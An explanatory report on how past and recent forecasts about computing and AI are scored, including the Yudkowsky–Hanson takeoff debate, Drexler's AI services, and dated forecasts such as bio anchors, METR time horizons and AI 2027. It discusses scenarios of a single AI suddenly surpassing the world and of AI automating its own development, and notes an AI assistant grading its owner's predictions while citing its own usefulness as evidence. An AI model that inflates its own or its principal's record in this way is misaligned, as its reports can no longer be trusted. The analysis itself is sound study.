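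The words "central" and "spread out" add to the difficulty, because a system can be both. At a 1982 conference of information managers, an informal poll covered about 300 people from well over 100 organizations. According to Scott Morton and Rockart, about 70% said their organizations had combined at least two of three functions (data processing, communications and office automation) under one head, and half had combined all three. A similar poll two years earlier had given sharply different results. Companies were therefore centralizing the management of computing while personal computers were spreading through their offices, so forecasters on both sides could have claimed success.

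Some of these predictions follow from costs and incentives that last longer than any particular machine. Sharing an expensive resource saves money whenever its users need it at different times, which applies to both McCarthy's time-sharing and cloud computing. Bell's prediction of a telephone exchange followed from the number of wires a city would need without one. The news site Quartz reviewed 25 predictions from 1993 to 1997 and found that the forecasters who got the big things right understood the technology well enough to work out what it would make possible, while those who went badly wrong had assumed that its current limits would last. Quartz picked its examples with hindsight, so they illustrate this pattern but don't test it.

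A forecaster who reasons correctly from one mechanism can still be wrong about the result. Grosch's law was a good reason to expect large shared computers until it stopped being true. Leavitt and Whisler correctly saw that computers would carry information to the top of an organization, but they did not consider who would control the computers. In most of these cases, several factors favor different arrangements. The savings from sharing a machine favor centralization, while slow or expensive communication and the wish to control one's own data favor local machines.

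One remedy is to state the condition along with the prediction, as in "Companies will rent computing for as long as large machines do more work per dollar than small ones." By 1985 the condition no longer held, so the prediction would have been neither right nor wrong, and anyone relying on it would have known to stop. Conditional predictions are more useful than unconditional ones, but scorers tend to drop either the condition or the whole claim. Kott and Perconti removed conditions from the statements they scored, and Mullins excluded claims that one thing would happen because of another.

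The present evidence favors the skeptic. Most of the undated predictions that people still discuss look at least partly right, but in the one complete list with a deadline, only three of the twelve structural predictions were right. That list comes from a single team with a strong belief in global institutions, so its 25% success rate can't be applied to structural predictions in general. Still, it suggests that selection explains much of the famous predictions' apparent success. The reply to the skeptic is strongest for the few predictions in which forecasters named a cost that someone could later measure, as Malone and his colleagues did.

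### When to judge an arrangement

Most scoring rules are based on the year in which something first happened. But an arrangement can become common, fade and return, so a prediction's score can depend on when it is judged. McCarthy's prediction looked fairly good in 1970, bad in 1985 and good again in 2015.

The 30% rule can't settle this because McCarthy's lecture gave no year and no basis for choosing a horizon. With a 30-year horizon, the target is 1991 and the window runs from 1982 to 2000, when most companies bought their own computers, so the prediction counts as wrong. With a 50-year horizon, the target is 2011 and the window runs from 1996 to 2026, so it counts as correct.

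If the forecaster gave a date, the scorer should use it. "Management in the 1980s" is about the 1980s, so downsizing in later decades shouldn't count in its favor. If there is no date, a reasonable choice is the lifetime of the decision that the forecast could have guided. A company choosing a computer in 1966 needed to know about the next ten years. An investor who backed a computer utility that year would have waited 40 years for Amazon's cloud service, which most funds would not do. For an engineer laying cable ducts meant to last half a century, 2015 is a fair year to check.

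A scorer could also fix several dates in advance and report the results for all of them. For the computer utility, checks in 1975, 1985, 1995, 2005 and 2015 would show that the prediction was partly right at first, then wrong for decades, then largely right. This takes more work than judging the prediction once, but it would stop both admirers and critics from choosing the year that suits them.

Albright's "Not Yet" grade was harmless for a list with a deadline, because it still counted against the forecast's average. But a prediction with no deadline can be graded "Not Yet" forever and never be counted as wrong. That would have been the right grade for the computer utility in 1985, and believers in a single world currency could claim it for their prediction today.

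## Disputes over what form advanced AI would take

The best-known structural predictions about AI come from an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small organization that once hoped to build a self-improving AI. He and Hanson debated in person in 2011 and kept writing about the subject until 2013. The collected text runs to about 700 pages.

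### A basement or an economy

Yudkowsky expected a single AI to make a sudden jump in ability, which became known as "foom". In the scenario he thought typical, a small team has a few deep insights and writes an AI that is smart enough to reprogram itself. Within weeks or even hours, the AI is far more capable than anything else in the world. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) reports that Yudkowsky suggested economic output could then plausibly grow by a factor of 100 billion billion in little more than a week.

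Hanson also expected very fast growth once machines could think. But he thought many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve together, with no single project far ahead.

The dispute depended on several narrower questions. If a few insights separate a weak AI from a superhuman one, a small team might find them all. If AI needs a huge stock of knowledge or thousands of small improvements, an industry is more likely to get there. It also matters whether one system's gains are useful to other systems. Suppose a company finds a way to make its AI learn twice as fast. If rivals can copy the method in a month, the company soon loses its lead, but if their systems are too different to use it, the lead can keep growing. Hardware matters too, because an AI that needs much more hardware has to buy or build it, which takes time and attracts attention.

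Yudkowsky's main evidence came from biology. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees can't do science, so he thought a small change in design could have enormous effects. Hanson relied on the history of technology, in which most inventions became useful through many small refinements.

### Scoring the debate fifteen years later

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor reviewed the debate and judged the predictions that by then had strong evidence for or against them. The contributor asked which man's view would have left a believer more surprised by what happened.

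| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky clearly right |
| Will AI programs arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky ahead, though both were very unsure |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs become standard | Hanson clearly right |
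| Will improvements to one AI spread to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson clearly right |
| Does progress depend on large amounts of computing power? | No, mainly on better algorithms | To a large extent | Hanson right |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Much less than people think | Yes | Unclear |
| Will a few deep insights be enough? | Yes, perhaps about ten | No, it will take many small ones | Depends on the interpretation |

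The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but thought other readers could reasonably call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

Hanson reasoned well about whether AI systems would share work. In 2008, Yudkowsky saw the variety of AI designs and expected it to keep systems from using one another's work. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many varieties and then converge on one. AI developers did converge on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can now help with language, images and speech.

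Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But between 2012 and 2020, the computing power that developers used to train AI systems doubled about every six months, and most of the gains in performance depended on that growth.

The evidence is mixed on how much advanced AI depends on human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. But general models such as GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This makes human examples less important, though the models still learn from human text first.

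The last question in the table covers both whether one system can work across many subjects and how many insights progress required. Yudkowsky has since said that he expected simple designs to work across many subjects, as GPT-3 did, and that Hanson expected separate training for each. The reviewer searched the debate but couldn't find Yudkowsky making that argument. Yudkowsky did predict that an AI with human-level ability in one difficult field would be able to learn many others, but a system can be broad without having a simple design. The reviewer thought Hanson's view fitted better on the number of insights required.

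These verdicts concern the premises and leave open the main question of whether one AI will suddenly pull far ahead. The size of AI projects is more direct evidence about whether a small team could cause such a jump.

Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, criticized Yudkowsky for implying that he was an excellent forecaster, and commenters returned to the 2008 debate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that AI projects already cost billions of dollars, so a takeover by a team of nine looked even less likely than it had in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2, and that small software teams often beat much larger ones. Ten months later, Zack Davis counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view but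 still expected some small groups to stay within a year of the leaders.

### Objections to the scores

The most serious objection concerns Hanson's admiration for Cyc. Hanson gets credit for saying that AI would need a lot of knowledge, but he expected people to enter much of it by hand. As Davis noted, Hanson predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use "random human writings". Language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc. Hanson had also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right design.

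Hanson was right that knowledge mattered but wrong about how AIs would get it. In 2008, following his advice might have meant funding Cyc, while following Yudkowsky's might have meant paying a few brilliant programmers to look for the right algorithm on cheap computers. Neither view gave investors much reason to buy thousands of graphics chips, which turned out to be the best investment. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side fits the past decade better than Yudkowsky's, but says Hanson clearly wasn't imagining anything like modern neural networks.

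Readers also questioned the verdict that Hanson was "clearly right" that AI systems can easily share what they have learned. Developers can adapt a trained model to a new task, and they can average two versions that started from the same model. But they can't usually merge two separately trained language models, and they mostly train each new generation from scratch. One reader said he would have given this point to Yudkowsky. The reviewer had mainly shown that people can reuse AI models, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about AIs trading knowledge with one another. Developers often train one model on another's output, which gives Hanson some support, but "clearly right" still seems too strong.

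Another reader doubted that computing power had been more important than ideas. Researchers given modern chips in 2008 might eventually have invented the transformer, but they might also have made fast progress on the computers they had if they had been given the later research papers instead. Nobody can run this experiment, and in practice cheaper chips also made it possible to test the ideas.

Davis raised the more general problem that asking who seems less surprised by events isn't the same as checking a forecasting record, because almost anyone can find reasons afterwards why their view fits what happened. In the same discussion, Christiano thought Yudkowsky had done unusually well on how important AI would become and on the success of general methods, but badly on small teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also writes forecasts about AI, gave more weight to Yudkowsky having taken AI seriously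 long before most people. Christiano and Kokotajlo could each defend their judgment because neither debater had given many probabilities or said in advance what would count against him.

The 2023 reviewer largely agreed, and advised readers to ignore people who boast about their record without naming specific predictions. The exercise still has some value because the reviewer worked through one long text, and so at least avoided picking only the passages that suited one side.

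### How far to defer to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky now believes that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, so people who can't judge the arguments themselves have a practical reason to care about his record. Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that these people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

Garfinkel gave several examples of Yudkowsky's overconfidence besides the basement scenario. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably by about 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel admitted that he had picked these examples because they were bad, and that a full review would surely look better.

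The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who do pioneering work always have mixed records, while more cautious people fail less often partly because they make few bold claims. In his view, someone like Yudkowsky is mainly useful for showing which ideas to take seriously. Readers can explore those ideas while giving less weight to his confidence in them.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the probabilities matter to anyone making decisions now. For example, someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should see little point in preventing deadly pandemics, because doing so would save people in the long run in only 1 in 10,000 cases. For someone who is 50% sure, preventing them is still worth about half as much as it would be without AI.

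Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not adequately supported its main conclusion, because it never weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his early insights. He still thought the examples showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. That seems right and is compatible with Ngo's point. Yudkowsky saw early that general AI could matter enormously, but this is little reason to trust his predictions about who would build it or how suddenly it would arrive.

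### Drexler's AI services

A decade after the debate began, Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different arrangement. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services, "comprehensive" because the services would eventually cover every task, including developing new services. Together they would be as capable as a single superintelligent agent, but no one system would have to understand everything and pursue goals of its own.

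Suppose a company wants an AI that designs batteries. In the single-agent picture, a general AI teaches itself chemistry and designs the batteries. In Drexler's picture, a set of AI services builds and tests a battery-design system, and the company then uses it. That system doesn't need to know how to build other AIs, or to keep changing itself after the tests.

Drexler expected this arrangement mainly because AI development is a collection of tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, running experiments and testing the results. As AI takes over more of these tasks, it improves faster, which helps automate the rest without any system having to rewrite itself. A self-transforming agent would also be harder to build, so he didn't think it would be the fastest route to superintelligence.

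He saw little reason to build one later either, since services that can create any new service would already provide whatever the agent could. Separate development also lets companies combine experience from many machines. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and update every car.

In Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson saw a resemblance between Drexler's position and his own. He recalled arguing that a sudden local jump was unlikely because innovation rarely comes in such big lumps, while Drexler's argument concerned the lumpiness of tasks.

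Scoring Drexler's prediction is difficult because he was partly giving advice. He called his model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019). If companies build powerful general agents, his prediction may have been wrong, or they may have ignored his advice. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* also points out that he never claimed agents were impossible. His report includes agents with defined tasks among the services.

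### How AI is arranged in late 2026

The strongest AI models now come from a few large companies. Each sells access to general models that can write software, translate, answer medical questions and do many other jobs. Customers run them as single agents or in large teams that divide the work. Other developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The best of these models are some months behind the leaders.

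This arrangement falls between Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions. The projects are far larger than the basement project Yudkowsky predicted, but they are concentrated in a few companies rather than spread across the economy, as Hanson predicted. General systems have done better than Hanson expected. So far, the short lag of the downloadable models fits his view that improvements spread.

Drexler's record is also mixed. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI through "a bunch of AI services" rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such services, but the description is fair. Companies mostly develop and test a model before releasing it, and they use existing models to help build the next ones. This is much closer to how Drexler expected AI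 to improve than to a program rewriting itself in isolation.

One general model now provides services for which Drexler expected many specialized systems. He acknowledged this when he reviewed his report in 2023. He thought the report's abstract model still fitted well, but wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Because of them, he also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected. In Hanson's terms, the tasks turned out lumpier than Drexler expected, because a single training process can make a model useful for thousands of them.

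Demand for agents is another weak point in Drexler's forecast. He thought that general agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services could provide, but the leading companies now promote agents that can take on long and varied assignments. A reader of his 2023 review suggested that people might want agents even if services meet the needs of the economy, because a person who wants more money might prefer an agent that can find ways to earn it with little supervision. Drexler could answer that today's agents are still services because people give them tasks and can stop them. That is mostly true, but as the tasks become more open-ended, the word "service" excludes fewer kinds of AI.

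The number of companies isn't evidence for or against his prediction, because he considered his model compatible with both strong and weak centralization. He predicted how the systems would fit together, not who would own them.

### Miessler's digital assistants

The security specialist Daniel Miessler made a similar prediction in his 2016 book, *The Real Internet of Things*. He expected everyone to have a digital assistant that dealt with businesses on their behalf. Services would be "designed (and/or retrofitted) to be consumed by Digital Assistants, not by humans."

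A decade later, his own AI assistant graded his AI predictions in *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* (Magnus, 2026) and rated the claim about services "mostly right". Its main evidence is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to use outside tools and data, which had more than 10,000 active public servers by December 2025. But businesses still design their services for people first and add access for AI later, so a stricter grader could say that the important part, "not by humans", hasn't come true. The assistant left open a closely related prediction, that people would deal with businesses through their assistants, because almost nobody shops that way yet.

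The first version of the scorecard had ten grades, seven of which counted as some form of right, and it credited the book with foreseeing products that already existed. Readers complained, and a revised version in August 2026 used stricter rules. Of 44 predictions, it now rates 9 as right, 13 as mostly right, 4 as wrong and 18 as still open. Among the 26 settled predictions, the hit rate is 85% if "mostly right" counts as a hit and 35% if only "right" does. It falls to 20% if only "right" counts as a hit and open predictions count as misses.

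Magnus discloses the obvious conflict of interest, and when Miessler and his assistant disagreed, they used the stricter grade. These steps help, but they can't correct a bias the two share. The assistant said the book's strongest prediction was that assistants would understand their users' preferences, and cited its own usefulness to Miessler as evidence.

### A later kind of AI from a small group

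Yudkowsky could still be right about what comes after today's AI, which large companies dominate. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a small group could build the first superintelligence using a very different method from today's language models. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that method to resemble the learning algorithm of the human brain.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a mostly uniform learning system. The instructions for building a human brain fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with the same basic brain that evolved on the African savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there must be a fairly simple core of intelligence that researchers haven't found. He thinks language models lack this core and make up for it with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

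He guesses that the new method could train a human-level system from scratch on one consumer graphics chip. Once the method was producing clearly impressive results, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. By comparison, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, projected millions of person-years of work. If he is right, tens of thousands of people and groups might then be able to train a superintelligence, and governments could not control it by monitoring large data centers.

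Byrnes thinks the step from "impressive" to "superintelligent" would be so short because the new AI wouldn't learn by imitating people. Imitation makes language models useful early, but he thinks it also holds them near the level of existing human knowledge. A system that works things out for itself would be useless for most of its development. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, it would have overcome most of the obstacles to superintelligence. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that took a lot of work to bring up to the level of a skilled human player but very little more to make far stronger than any human.

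One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that overlooked breakthroughs on this scale are rare, but points to wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as examples. He also notes that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize. Many proofs look simple afterwards but were hard to find, and he thinks the core of intelligence could be similar.

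A second objection is that language models might discover the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts it and isn't sure it would matter, because the dangerous period would come afterwards. But it would matter a great deal for his prediction about who makes the discovery first. A company running thousands of capable AI researchers could test far more ideas than a few people with a graphics chip. If AI does most of the searching, the discovery is more likely to happen inside a large company, even if the finished method needs little computing.

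The brain is evidence that a very efficient general learner is possible, but not that researchers can find one with little effort or that the last steps will be quick. Evolution needed a vast number of trials to produce the human brain, and Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess based on his view of how brains work. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that the long series of small algorithmic improvements in language models came largely from their reliance on data and computing, and so wouldn't recur with a brain-like AI. That would weaken one reason to expect slow progress, but only if brain-like AI avoids the same reliance.

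Byrnes thinks language models will never, for example, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. That prediction makes his view easier to check than the original basement scenario. If a language model built such a company without help, his main reason for expecting a different kind of AI would be gone. The size of today's AI companies is only weak evidence against him, because he agrees that language models need large companies to build them.

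## Dated AI forecasts checked so far

Enough of the dates in five well-known AI forecasts from 2020 to 2025 have passed for people to start grading them. The predictions checked so far looked only one to six years ahead, so they are a much weaker test than the older studies, in which scorers often waited decades. The most important claims, about when AI will match or surpass people at nearly all intellectual work (often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), mostly aren't due yet. Graders can check earlier steps, such as test scores, spending and which companies are ahead. Unlike Yudkowsky and Hanson in their debate, most of these forecasters gave dates or numbers for such steps.

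### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train an AGI, in the report that Luu criticized in his reply to Karnofsky. Cotra made several guesses at how much computation the training would need, most of them based on the human brain. The largest was the number of calculations in all animal brains throughout evolution. She then estimated the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently researchers use it. It depends on how much companies spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation a task requires. Her answer centered on the 2050s.

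Scott Alexander reviewed the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He relied on John Crox's comparison of the inputs to a later version of the model with data from the research group Epoch AI. The forecasts of spending and of the price of computation were close. But algorithms improved by a factor of about 3 a year, compared with a forecast of 1.3, and effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with a forecast of 3.6.

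Alexander estimates that the model required growth of about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At 3.6 times a year, this takes about 22 years, and at 10.7 times a year it takes about 12. Correcting only the figure for algorithms shortens the 22 years to about 13, so this one input accounts for most of the error.

Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow problem with a clear benchmark. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and the 2012 system had become an easy target. Even using the paper's rate would have shortened the 22 years by only about four. Cotra had written that she spent less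 time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

Luu was therefore right that one uncertain input could dominate the result, but that input wasn't the price of computation, which Cotra got about right. The blogger Nostalgebraist made a similar complaint about computing prices and warned that the forecast for algorithms was based on very little evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect.

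Alexander says the report's date is about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with what people expect now, and AGI could still take until the 2050s. He also co-wrote a rival forecast with a much earlier date. The errors in the report's inputs are better established, though nobody can yet check the other half of the calculation, which is how much computation AGI needs.

### Two forecasts from before ChatGPT

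In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of the next five years. For each year, he tried to describe what seemed most likely given what he had written for the earlier years.

One reader who reread Kokotajlo's story in 2025 found it surprisingly prescient. Kokotajlo predicted large investments in language-model products that didn't quite work, elaborate systems in which models check and direct one another, and a lull in progress around 2024. He also expected people to keep arguing about whether the models really understood anything.

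The dates were less consistently accurate. Kokotajlo expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a program that ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league. The 30% rule would have allowed an error of a little over a year either way. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to help divide the internet into separate political territories, which hasn't happened to nearly the extent he described. He expected AI assistants to be finally becoming useful in 2026, which looks cautious now that AI agents have proved open theorems in mathematics.

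Kokotajlo later recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the story was about right when he published it. That makes the story less remarkable as one person's foresight, but suggests that people working on a technology can predict its progress a few years ahead. As with other famous forecasts, its reputation is probably inflated because people tend to remember the forecasts that came true.

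The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament avoids that problem because the institute recorded everyone's answers in advance. The participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. They gave probabilities, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. The institute compared the answers with events in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI.

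The clearest case was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Several AI systems went on to get full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the superforecasters gave the result AI achieved a 9.3% chance, and the experts gave it 21.4%.

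The same improvement in language models raised all the scores, so these results don't count as independent failures. But general forecasting skill evidently gave the superforecasters no advantage here, and the experts did somewhat better.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithms, assuming that each would add about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they multiply effective compute by about ten every year, very close to Epoch's 10.7. His central input was far more accurate than Cotra's, but he had four more years of data, so this doesn't show that he was the better forecaster.

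His best-known claim was that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He also predicted that spending would rise rapidly towards trillion-dollar computing clusters, that the US government would have a formal AI project by 2027 or 2028, and that open models, which anyone can download, would decline.

In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside grader checked eight of Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions with a lot of help from an AI model. The grader rated three as on track: AI outperforming college graduates at office work, growth in effective compute, and growth in spending, which had been even faster than Aschenbrenner expected. The grader marked the prediction that open models would decline as wrong, left the predictions about AGI and the government project undecided, and considered two about superintelligence too early to grade.

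The verdict on open models depends on what Aschenbrenner's argument required. In mid-2026, the best open models were three to six months behind the leading private ones. A commenter argued that private companies clearly keep an advantage, since investors pay so much for it. The grader replied, on a fair reading of the essay, that Aschenbrenner wanted governments to treat AI secrets as a lasting source of national power, which makes little sense if anyone can download something nearly as good within months. The grader would reopen the question if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

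In March 2026 another evaluator, Jamie Harris, called revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner expected annualized AI revenue of about $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest figure Harris found was $60 billion. Revenue has grown a lot since then. OpenAI's rose from roughly $25 billion a year in the spring to about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal.

Aschenbrenner's $100 billion revenue prediction was wrong by a factor of two or more for OpenAI alone, but it may have been only a few months early for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In the spring, the two companies together took in about $45 billion a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, estimated that the leading companies' revenue was then growing 8-fold a year. If that had continued, the two companies' combined revenue would have passed $100 billion in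 late summer.

### METR's time horizons

Several of these forecasts now depend on a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, has the models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length to find where it crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is calculated the same way but is shorter, because the model has to succeed more often.

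In 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a longest horizon of 27 hours for a public model. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so the seven-month trend would have given about seven hours by the time of the update, roughly a quarter of the reported figure. The comparison is approximate because METR has since added longer and harder tasks.

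METR's time horizon trend is easier to trust than the length of any one horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that factor equals about four months of progress.

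Some tenfold increases in AI time horizons are harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for the models, so a horizon can grow quickly for a while without a matching improvement in ability.

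Tasks with checkable answers also leave out much of what people do at work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Even if a forecast of the time horizon is correct, a forecaster who uses it to predict when AI will run a research program could choose a date that is far too early.

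Cotra used this measure for a new forecast in January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. Soon afterwards, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecast was too low. METR's latest figure is 27 hours, well inside her range and close to her median. The harder tasks may have lowered that figure, but the episode shows that grading a forecast a few weeks into its year can be misleading.

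### AI 2027 and its changing grade

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI could automate its own development and then surpass people. The scenario draws on trends, war games and expert feedback. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year.

The *AI 2027* forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Events could therefore move somewhat more slowly than in the story and still roughly match the pace the forecasters expected.

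An outside reader concluded in *Checking in on AI-2027* that by the autumn of 2025 reality was only about a month behind the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, reported slower progress in its own first grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared how far each measure had moved with how far it should have moved under the scenario. The overall pace was about 65%, where 100% would mean that events were keeping up with the scenario.

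The two gradings sometimes used different scores for the same model. In the scenario, coding agents score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The AI Futures Project gave the best actual score by then as 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1, while the outside reader gave the same model 80%. Developers often publish a second, higher score for runs where a model makes several attempts and submits the best one. The best score was 72% when the scenario began, so using 80% instead of 74.5% raises progress on this test from about 20% to about 60% of the predicted pace.

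The 65% is an average across categories of prediction. Counting each prediction equally raises the mean to 75% and gives a median of 84%, because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. To their credit, the forecasters preferred the lower figure because they regard computing power as less central to the pace of AI than what AI models can do.

Their time-horizon prediction got two grades because their original graph had an error. Progress on the 80% horizon was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model actually implied. The graph would have misled anyone who relied on it, even though the model's prediction was close.

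In August 2026 the forecasters graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the improvement came from faster progress, but they had also dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had turned out badly. Because they also dropped some predictions about computing power, the net effect of the changes isn't obvious.

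The biggest revision came in November. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

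In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the low end of METR's range is correct, events have not outpaced the scenario.

By contrast, the time horizon appears to be behind the forecast. The forecasters' model, run at the speed of AI 2027, predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The best public models are at 27 hours, even by the easier 50% standard. If that figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will take nearly eight more months to reach 120. Companies have better unreleased models, and METR's tasks have changed, but the gap seems too large for these to explain fully.

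Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much bigger gap. The 80% horizons in AI 2027 are more than 100 times as long as those he calculates from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The comparison isn't quite fair, because AI 2027's horizons refer to well-defined coding tasks and real research is messier. But it is a good objection to the view that a three-week horizon means AI can do three weeks of a researcher's job. Both sets of numbers could be right if AI speeds up research considerably while people still have to direct it every few hours.

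### Whether AI forecasts err early or late

The table sorts the results by kind of claim. A dash means the graders discussed here had no clear claim of that kind to judge.

| Forecast | Capability | Timeline | Structure | Effect | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | More computation would keep improving AI: right so far | Inputs much too slow; AGI date still open | – | – | A co-author of AI 2027 |
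| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Mostly right | Mixed; Diplomacy about three years late | Internet splits into political territories: mostly wrong | Powerful AI propaganda: overstated | Readers, informally |
| Tournament, 2022 | Test scores underestimated | Too late | – | – | The organizers |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Office work on track | Revenue somewhat early; AGI by 2027 open | Open models fade: wrong; US project: open | – | Outsiders using AI |
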